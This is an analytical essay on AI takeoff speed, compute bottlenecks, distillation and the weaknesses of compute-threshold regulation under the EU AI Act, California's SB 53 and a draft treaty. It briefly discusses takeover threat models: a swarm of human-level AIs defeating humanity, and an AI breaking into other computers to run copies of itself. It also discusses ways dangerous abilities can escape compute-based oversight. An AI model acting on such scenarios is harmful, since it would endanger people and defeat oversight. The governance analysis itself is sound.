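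Efficiency gains don't let a company run more useful experiments if those experiments have to be done at the level of the largest models. A tenfold gain lets it run ten times as many experiments on GPT-4-level models. But if it uses the gain to train a far better model, and only experiments at that model's level are useful, it can run no more useful experiments than before.

Davidson replies that this has already been tested. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of nearly full-size experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

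That argument is weaker if the progress didn't come from new ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to the Transformer, whose advantage grew as developers used more compute. If they are right, larger training runs produced much of the measured progress, which would explain why it didn't slow when developers ran fewer large experiments. A software intelligence explosion would not have the same growth in compute.

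Gains that appear only at large scale also make it harder to choose between ideas. Suppose two changes each save half the compute in a small model, so researchers can't tell them apart with a single test at that size. The first always saves half, while the efficiency gain from the second doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At a million times the compute, the first still gives a twofold gain, while the second gives a 128-fold gain.

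A series of small tests at different sizes could show how a design's advantage changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues saw the Transformer's advantage widen this way. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one design will perform at large scale is easier than finding the best of thousands, and developers needed very large training runs to notice their mistake about model size.

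Eth and Davidson also raise the concern that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. If hardware were fixed, researchers would stay at one scale, use up its easy improvements, and then find each new one harder.

Davidson has other reasons to expect compute to matter less than the economic estimates suggest. Most of those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a 10,000-fold change. They also cover only changes in the number of workers, not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

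Substitution between inputs also tends to be easier in the long run. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could switch to improvements that need little experimental compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. The CES formula treats every input as necessary, but a company may need only one unblocked route to better AI.

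Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and this one comes last. It seems the strongest to me too. A shortage of chips makes some kinds of research slow, and 20 million researchers would have a strong reason to try the others. But nobody knows whether those lead far beyond human ability, and we can't tell from the past decade, because developers could always use more compute instead.

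### Too many researchers at once

Even with enough chips, extra researchers may not be able to work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that in standard models, enough research effort can speed up progress without limit. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times.

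He therefore adds a limit to the usual model. The amount of useful research effort equals the total effort available or the amount that researchers can carry out in parallel, whichever is smaller. Better tools and organisation raise the second amount, and he calls them parallelisation technology. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the standard result is unchanged.
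- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research is improving, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The limit exists partly because experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. A training run can't calculate its thousandth adjustment before its first. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily make any of them finish sooner. The company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible combination of parameter values at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) combinations even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1.

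The largest training runs can take three months or more, so waiting for each new generation could slow progress considerably. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. A company whose methods become 30 times more efficient could finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. If each run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

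The other source is coordination, since researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AIs doing research have an advantage here, because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know. Trammell expects this to give a large one-off gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

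AIRA2 provides a small test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran different numbers of agents, each with its own chip, and again measured the percentage of human entries they beat:

| Agents | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing no results | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did much better than one, but eight did no better than four. Compute doubled along with the agents, so a shortage of chips can't explain this. Higher scores were also possible, since eight agents using Gemini 3.1 reached 83.1. The margins of error, about three and a half points, could hide a small gain. Eight agents that didn't share results scored about the same as one agent.

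Parallel work also had benefits, though. Eight agents that shared their results did better after 18 hours than one agent did after six days, using the same total chip time. Trying several approaches at once seems to have kept them from getting stuck on one mediocre solution.

The experiment can't show what more researchers would achieve with the same compute, because every agent came with a chip. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, lets experimenters vary the budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, but measuring the bottleneck also requires varying the number of researchers independently. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the results of such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies. They proposed giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, and using AI agents in place of people if that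 cost too much. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

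## What would each answer mean for the speed of takeoff?

A developer that wants to run more AI researchers can buy more chips or reduce the computation each researcher uses. How far that computation can fall depends on which of four possibilities is true of search. Search may need a lot of computation every time anyone uses it, or only the first time, after which developers can copy the results. Or much of the computation may be wasted, in which case better methods could remove the waste gradually or a new method could remove it suddenly.

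### A thousand researchers, a year later

Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and it buys no more chips for a year. If the computation each researcher needs can't fall, the developer can still run only 1,000 at the end of the year.

If AI gets cheaper to run, the developer can run more AI researchers. The price of reaching a given test score has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, but part of that comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a developer that isn't buying any. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have gained 49% a year in performance per dollar since 2023. Dividing the five- to tenfold drop by 1.49 to remove that gain leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7, so a developer that started the year with 1,000 AI researchers would finish it with about 3,400 to 6,700. Using Epoch AI's 90% range for the chip gain, 36% to 66%, only widens the result to between 3,000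 and 7,400.

The threefold yearly saving that Gundlach and colleagues found, which also leaves out thinner profit margins, would give about 3,200 researchers.

Most developers do buy chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If this developer's stock grew at the same rate, the numbers would be:

| Computation per researcher | Researchers on the same chips | With 2.6 times the computing power |
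|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fall | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Falls 3.2-fold | 3,200 | 8,300 |
| Falls 6.7-fold | 6,700 | 17,400 |

The 2.6 already includes the gains from better chips. Epoch AI also finds that capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold, which would raise the 2,600 in the top row to 4,600. Multiplying the other rows by 4.6 could count some of the gain twice, because chips that are especially good at running agents have probably lowered prices too.

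The example is simplified. It treats prices as a measure of computation and assumes that research gets cheaper as fast as test questions do. It also uses prices for the best-value models. Under Zhu's index of the whole market, in which prices only halve each year, the developer would have about 1,300 researchers. Finally, the example assumes that all the chips are used to run researchers, which leaves none for their experiments.

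Most importantly, it also keeps the quality of the researchers fixed. The cost of running the best available model has risen three- to 18-fold a year. A developer that always switched to the best model would need more computation for each researcher, so after a year its original chips would run only about 40 to 220 researchers, though these would be better ones.

Progress also rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel on a fixed stock of chips makes progress about 23% faster. On that assumption, 3,200 researchers make progress about 1.4 times as fast as 1,000 do, and 6,700 about 1.8 times as fast.

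### If every use stays costly

If search can't be made to use less compute, the speed of takeoff depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that getting from human level to far beyond it takes 1,000 times as much effective compute. If the stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year and methods didn't improve, takeoff would last seven and a half years.

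Developers could put a larger share of the world's chips into training, which would let training compute grow faster than the chip supply for a while. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. But training compute can't outgrow the chip supply forever, and a new data centre using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

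The limit would last a long time, but it wouldn't keep AI near human level. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that present kinds of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and that ordinary computing could become more than a million times more efficient than today before reaching its physical limit. Chip production could grow another 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy that people could capture on Earth. Together, the million-fold and 100,000-fold gains would let computing power grow about 10^11-fold, which would take more than 25 years at 2.5-fold a year.

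Hardly anyone holds the pure version of this view. Jacob Cannell comes close in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where he calls a very fast takeoff possible but unlikely, though he allows for some savings in software. Ord forecasts that most further gains will need more reasoning on every task, but his forecast covers only reinforcement learning.

If they are roughly right, the first human-level AI could cost more to run than hiring a person to do the same job. Ord thinks this would give researchers a chance to study such systems, and political leaders a chance to see them, before the systems changed society. He also points out that needing 100 times more computation can slow each copy down instead of reducing the number of copies. Dario Amodei has put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would bring them down to human speed or slower.

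### Can today's model preview the next one?

Thinking that takes a lot of compute might also give people warning of what is coming. The September 2024 forum post about longer chains of thought argued that anyone who wanted to know what GPT-5 could do, if OpenAI trained it with 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, should try giving GPT-4 100 times the inference compute.

The post's author saw this as a safety benefit. To find out whether the next model could design a biological weapon, a developer could ask the current model, which has already been through safety testing, to produce a design without building anything. If it fails with 100 times the usual inference compute, its successor should fail with the usual amount. Dangerous abilities would then appear one at a time in a familiar model, whereas otherwise they might all appear together in a new model that hadn't yet had any safety training.

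One of readers' three main objections was that longer thinking reaches a plateau. One reader wrote that no amount of inference would let GPT-2 solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The author replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason at length, and that a small model with such training might do surprisingly well. Another reader compared the model to a person who has spent 20 years failing to solve a problem that a more capable person can solve in a month, and said another 20 years probably wouldn't help. The author answered that nobody has seen what a person could do with thousands of years to think, so human experience can't settle the question.

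Later evidence mostly supports the readers. Epoch AI found that newer models can do some tasks that earlier models couldn't, however much inference the earlier models used. A hundredfold increase in inference may also be too small a test, because by the exchange rates Jones and Ord worked with, matching 100 times more training takes 200 to 1,000 times more inference. So if a model fails at a task with 100 times more inference, that is only weak reassurance that its successor will fail too.

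The author had also suggested that Transformers might already be about as good as any design at turning extra compute into ability, so a better design would improve efficiency only by a constant factor. A reader objected that a constant factor of 100 would be enormous if every other kind of progress were slow, which seems right. At 2.5-fold a year, chip supply takes five years to grow a hundredfold, while a design 100 times more efficient would bring the same gain as soon as it was ready. Present trends therefore show roughly how fast AI will improve if nobody finds anything better, but they don't set an upper limit on progress. The preview test has the same weakness, because it works only if the next model is a larger version of the present one.

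The remaining objection was about time. A language model writes about 100 tokens a second around the clock. One reader guessed that a person thinks at the equivalent of one token a second for eight hours a day, which makes the model 300 times faster, so it could need 300 times as much thinking as a person and still finish on the same day. At these speeds, 20 years of human thought comes to about 200 million tokens, which a model could write in just over three weeks. So even if human-level AI needs very long reasoning, the first copies may not be slow, though there would be fewer of them.

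### If the search only has to happen once

If the developer can distil long reasoning into answers that take a hundredth of the computation, its chips can run 100,000 AI researchers instead of 1,000. The gain arrives as soon as the distilled model is ready, but the next gain requires a new search for answers the model can't already produce.

Progress therefore depends on how quickly the developer can get the computation for a new search at each higher level of ability. If each level takes ten times as much search as the last, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the levels arrive about two and a half years apart. Between levels, the developer can run an enormous number of AI researchers at the level it has already reached, because each takes little computation to run. These researchers can't avoid the next search, but they may find ways to make it smaller.

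Ord considers two possible futures for reasoning models, one where they still need long reasoning for every answer and one where repeated rounds of long reasoning and distillation remove that need. He warns that if this process works for language models, it could make takeoff look more abrupt from outside. A company could go through many rounds without releasing a model, so the public might see nothing until the best version came out.

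The large number of copies matters even if none of them is smarter than a person. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* discusses researcher Holden Karnofsky's scenario in which a swarm of human-level AIs defeats humanity because they think faster and coordinate better. For this to happen, the developer must be able to run a huge number of them soon after creating the first. If every copy needs long reasoning, the swarm starts small, but one round of successful distillation would make it large.

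### If better methods remove the waste gradually

Most detailed models of takeoff assume that AI keeps getting more efficient as researchers improve it. Progress then depends on how quickly researchers find and test ideas, and continues until no waste is left to remove or the remaining ideas become too hard to find.

The best-known example is Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, described in a report from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. In the model, the length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by an average speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows on the way, as companies spend more and AI takes over more of the research.

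Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. He thinks effective compute will probably be growing more than fivefold a year by the time of takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at a steady fivefold and two years at a hundredfold. But the distance might be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making a model three times larger takes roughly ten times as much training compute under the usual scaling rules. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of our tasks and we can do all of them, a factor of ten may be enough.

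He then compared two assumptions about how much training compute AI would need to do all cognitive tasks, using the methods of 2020:

| Chance that takeoff takes less than | If AI needs 10^36 FLOP | If AI needs 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A requirement 100,000 times smaller shortens takeoff by less than one might expect, because the total requirement affects when takeoff starts more than how long it lasts. A larger requirement lengthens takeoff mainly because full automation is then more likely to be much harder than partial automation, and because developers will have used up some of the easy ways to grow, such as taking a larger share of the world's chips, before takeoff begins. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AI needed at least 10^38 FLOP.

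These forecasts stop when AI can do everything that people can. Davidson's separate best guess is that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, mostly because there would be so many AI researchers. The model also assumes that developers improve and scale up present methods, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of an entirely new method.

Forethought models what happens after AI has taken over AI research. It assumes that AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally good ones, each thinking 30 times as fast, on a fixed stock of chips. The simulation's results depend mainly on how much faster progress becomes at the start, whether it then speeds up or slows down, and how much waste can be removed.

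To estimate the waste, Forethought guesses that the AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, about 10,000 times as much as a human lifetime. It then estimates how much better than a person a learner could be. A model could study for the equivalent of thousands of years, which might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. It could also skip subjects like poetry and history that a human AI researcher spends time on (3 to 10), learn from better material (3 to 300), and use algorithms that wouldn't work in a brain (3 to 100). With a few smaller items, these multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought lowers the top to 10^10 in case some gains overlap, then accounts for the gap between the AI and a person, for a total between 10^6 and 10^16. Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated the waste at about 10^13.

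Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats the range as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Its results are:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress would be similar to the step from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, or from that version to o3, but starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI.

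Most of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up. Forethought guesses that software progress would start out eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range from 2 to 32, and that software has been responsible for half of all AI progress. On those guesses, one year would bring eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of total AI progress, even without further acceleration. Forethought's central estimate for r, the returns to research effort, is 1.2, so each doubling of software quality initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Making ten years of total progress in one year would require either a much larger initial speed-up or substantial acceleration, with limits far enough away for that acceleration to continue.

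The estimate of r is fragile. Forethought starts with 1.4, based on data on image recognition. It doubles this because more efficient training also makes AI smarter, then raises it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main stage of training. It then lowers the estimate three times because the number of chips is fixed and ideas get harder to find. Without either of the increases, r would be below 1 and progress would slow down.

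One of Forethought's reductions multiplies r by 9/16 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers on which to discover new methods. This figure again comes from data on image recognition. In the language-model results of Gundlach and colleagues, the saving at a fixed small scale, measured in doublings, was only about a third of the saving at the growing scale of real models. Using a third instead of 9/16 would lower r to about 0.7. That calculation relies on a long extrapolation, so it doesn't show that Forethought is wrong, but it does show how much r depends on whether discovering new methods requires larger computers.

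Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, reaches a value close to 1 by a different route. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. If AI learns to do more tasks but never uses compute more efficiently, the developer has to spread the same 1,000 researchers over more work. If AI becomes more efficient but some tasks still need people, those people become the bottleneck.

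His central estimate is that the compute needed to run AI at a given level falls about 2.5-fold a year, so the compute that runs 1,000 AI researchers would run 2,500 a year later. The number of researchers at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year in recent years. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The return on expanding the range of tasks is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

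When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. It accelerated in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, and the model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. But it gives a good reason to care about how much compute search needs, because if that amount can't fall, chips remain the limit even when AI can do nearly all of the research.

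### If a new method removes it suddenly

Steven Byrnes predicts a sudden breakthrough of this kind in *Foom & Doom 1*. Until somebody finds the method, the missing idea limits progress, and nobody can forecast for how long. Afterwards, very little may hold progress back. 1,000 AI researchers could finish even 30 person-years of further research, the top of Byrnes's range, in 11 days if they never had to wait for each other or for an experiment. Trammell's argument about parallel work is a good reason to expect the research to take longer.

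A long period of computation-heavy search could make the change more abrupt when a better method arrives. While every answer takes a lot of computation, companies need many chips to sell AI, and buying more is also the most reliable way to improve it. They still have those chips when the better method arrives. This is called a hardware or compute overhang.

The developer in the earlier example, which has 1,000 researchers, could run 100,000 if someone immediately found a method that cut the computation a hundredfold. If search instead keeps needing as much computation as it does now for five years, while the developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the developer will have almost 100 times as much computing power and can run nearly 100,000 researchers without the discovery. The same hundredfold cut would then add almost ten million researchers at once, and the rest of the world would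 have no time to build anything in response.

The overhang would be smaller if the new method couldn't use the old chips well. One reader of the 2024 post suggested encouraging this by building hardware that runs GPT-style models very efficiently but is poor at everything else. The chips might also be too spread out for training. Ord notes that companies can divide the work of answering questions among many sites, whereas training benefits from having the chips together. Scattered chips could still run millions of copies of a finished model, and they would hardly slow a method that trains on as little hardware as Byrnes expects.

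Large discoveries may depend on having a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances and some small experiments by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, so researchers couldn't have developed them on small models and then scaled them up. The team concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely. But if the team is right, years of buying chips would also make the next large discovery easier to find, and that discovery would tend to come when there were already many chips to run it on.

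Until then, forecasters would learn very little from slow progress. Prices, test scores and chip sales could look the same for five years whether search was going to stay costly permanently or someone was about to find a way to avoid the cost.

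## What would each answer mean for rules based on computing power?

Some governments already use compute thresholds, which apply the strictest safety requirements only to developers who train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. This approach relies on dangerous abilities always taking a huge training run. It works badly if someone can reach those abilities by running a smaller model for longer on each problem, copying a large one, or finding a method that needs few chips.

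### Why regulators count operations

Chips are easier to regulate than ideas. Only a few companies make the best ones, and a government can count chips, trace who bought them and look for the power supply they need.

Training compute also reduces a model to a single number that its developer can work out in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate for a large language model:

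training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they can warn a regulator before there is any model to test. The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

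### The thresholds in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is above the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable to theirs.

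These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that its AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mentions no change to the 10^25 presumption. The main delay is to the rules for AI systems in high-risk uses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were being negotiated, explains that this delay doesn't directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

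The United States has no equivalent federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California used the same figure in SB 53, a law that came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

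The two thresholds still in force differ in what they include. The California column follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data with another model | Counts if the data stay private | The law doesn't mention it |
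| Inference when people use the model | Doesn't count | The law doesn't mention it |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

An earlier version of the California bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025). The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

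### If ability comes from thinking during use

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference during deployment, when a model answers its users, from inference inside the laboratory, when a developer uses long reasoning to train a better model. Training thresholds don't account for capability gained from inference during deployment. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. It would then match a model well over both thresholds while remaining well under them itself.

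The example follows from a rule of thumb in the essay's first version, from February 2025, where Ord suggested adding up factors of ten like this:

effective factors of ten = factors of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference.

For the model in the example, that gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 10^27. By the same rule, the model would need 27 times more inference to match one at the EU's threshold, and about 700 times more to match one at California's.

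The rule stops working once extra thinking no longer helps, and many techniques reach that point well before the compute used for thinking has grown by a factor of 10,000. Ord notes that pushing that limit higher takes a lot of research and engineering, though OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model. Thinking also helps most where someone can check the answer, so a compute threshold could become a poor guide to mathematical ability but remain a reasonable guide to other abilities.

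In February, Ord wrote that inference could make the whole approach of using compute thresholds unworkable. By October, he thought it complicated thresholds but didn't necessarily justify dropping them. Models above the threshold can think for longer too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones trained with a great deal of compute. His later view seems right for finding the most capable model in the world. It is less reassuring about specific dangerous abilities, because a model can have one without being the best in the world.

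Long thinking needs chips, but whether anyone would notice them depends on how many questions the model answers. Suppose the 90-billion-parameter model writes 10 million tokens on one question. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 100 minutes on a chip that does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A million such questions a day would keep about 70,000 chips busy. A government would almost certainly notice a company that sold long thinking on that scale, but it would have little chance of noticing someone who rented a few chips for an afternoon to get one dangerous answer.

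Ord similarly concludes that long thinking makes stealing a model less worthwhile for a thief who wants to serve many customers, because the thief still has to pay for the thinking. But it makes more models worth stealing for a thief who wants help with a single weapon.

Even the 70,000 chips don't have to be in one place, since a company can spread this work over many sites and suppliers. Ord therefore expects heavy use of inference to weaken data centre monitoring, checks on who rents chips, and export controls. A regulator might see that a country's total chip use was rising but not which model was causing the increase.

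### If the thinking happens inside the laboratory

In the EU, inference used to train a model mostly counts toward the threshold. The Commission requires developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, so a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. California also counts compute used for reinforcement learning. A developer that relies heavily on search during training is therefore more likely to cross a threshold than its pre-training compute alone would suggest.

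Oversight may still come too late. Ord points out that the EU threshold triggers oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. Until then, outsiders would judge the company's progress by an older product. The Commission expects developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so a developer with no plans to sell may not have to give notice.

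SB 53 does better here because it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The companies carry out these assessments themselves, and the summaries cover risks rather than how fast the models are improving. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

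Developers can also leave out of the EU's count any compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient way to train. The count therefore misses much of the search that goes into AI research. It is unclear whether this exemption will still apply when AI agents run the experiments and learn the lessons, and by then research could be using most of a company's chips.

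### If a small model can learn the results

A compute threshold can cover the developer that first runs a costly search but not everyone who learns from the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the original.

A rule based on computing power may have to count the compute used to write a model's training examples. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens, and a small model with 20 billion parameters learns from the best 2 trillion. Writing all the examples takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training the small model takes 2.4 × 10^23. If the examples stay private, the small model's developer counts both, and the total is about twice the EU threshold. If somebody has published the examples, the developer counts only the training, which is about a fortieth of the threshold,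 even though the model is equally capable.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate published examples, because developers may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. The reason is sensible, but the exemption lets developers train any number of capable models on one dataset that took a lot of compute to generate, without having to report any of them. A company that trains on a rival's private answers should in principle count the compute the rival used to generate them, but it would have to guess how large the rival's model was.

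Modifying a model raises the same problem. Under a rough test in the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on that developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3 × 10^24. But in Ord's illustration of how OpenAI built o1, the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason added only about 1% to the cost of pre-training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers for Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases of fine-tuning quickly changing what open-weight models could do with far less than a third of the original compute.

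California's law has a similar gap. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that uses little compute to modify someone else's model doesn't count.

AI abilities already spread quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best scores of any model from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on the tests, so the real delay could be somewhat longer. Such a card costs a few thousand dollars, and a rule that covers only enormous training runs does not cover people who run models on one.

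Distillation has also become a subject of diplomatic dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

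Both descriptions come from unnamed people and would lead to different policies. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could slow their rivals by limiting access to their models' answers. If it is only one of several, the rivals would still catch up a little later despite those limits. In both cases, the rivals' models would be more capable than their training compute suggests.

### Caps on training compute

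Some people want to use a computing threshold as a ceiling. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP worldwide. Owners would also have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

A ceiling on compute is also a ceiling on ability only for as long as methods stay the same. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The number of years until it fits under a lower limit depends on the catch-up rate:

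| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A compute cap set 100 times below the danger level would last little more than a year if catch-up happened at the fastest rate in the MIRI team's own range.

The table probably understates how effective a worldwide cap would be. Some of the measured catch-up came from distilling better models, and some from methods whose advantage grows with scale. If nobody could train anything larger, both sources would eventually run out. Catch-up from new ideas would continue, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient methods. That restriction would be much harder to enforce, because a researcher can test a small idea on a few chips.

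Efficiency gains also help the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes this argument by distinguishing an access effect, which lets more people reach a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get further with the compute it has. If methods become ten times as efficient, someone with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, and a company with 10^26 can do what would have taken 10^27. The company still has 100 times as much compute, so it will probably encounter a new dangerous ability first.

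The best argument for keeping thresholds even if efficiency improves fast is that a rule covering only the largest developers can give everyone else warning of a new ability, though it can't stop the ability from spreading. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would reach the same ability about two years later if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and just over one year later if it falls 60-fold. In that time a government could, for example, get companies to repair software that the new models can attack. A year may be enough to fix a browser, but probably not to prepare hospitals for an engineered disease.

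The argument assumes that the largest developers learn of a better method at about the same time as everyone else. A small group that discovered one and kept it secret could get ahead of them.

### If a powerful method needs few chips

Byrnes expects this case. His estimate for training human-level AI comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 500 times below the EU's threshold, 5,000 times below California's and 50 times below the proposed treaty's cap. It is even below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Sixteen H100s at full speed could do that training in about two weeks, and the treaty wouldn't require the owner to register a cluster that small.

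Byrnes is therefore pessimistic about controlling this kind of AI through its hardware. The Commission could still designate a model based on its abilities, but it would first have to know that the model existed, and nothing about the training run would have drawn attention to it.

Control over chips would still limit how many copies someone could run. If each copy needs one graphics card, a million copies need a million cards, and a government might notice someone buying that many. This would constrain a small group, but not a company that already has a huge stock of chips, or an AI that can break into other people's computers.

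### Alternatives to a fixed training threshold

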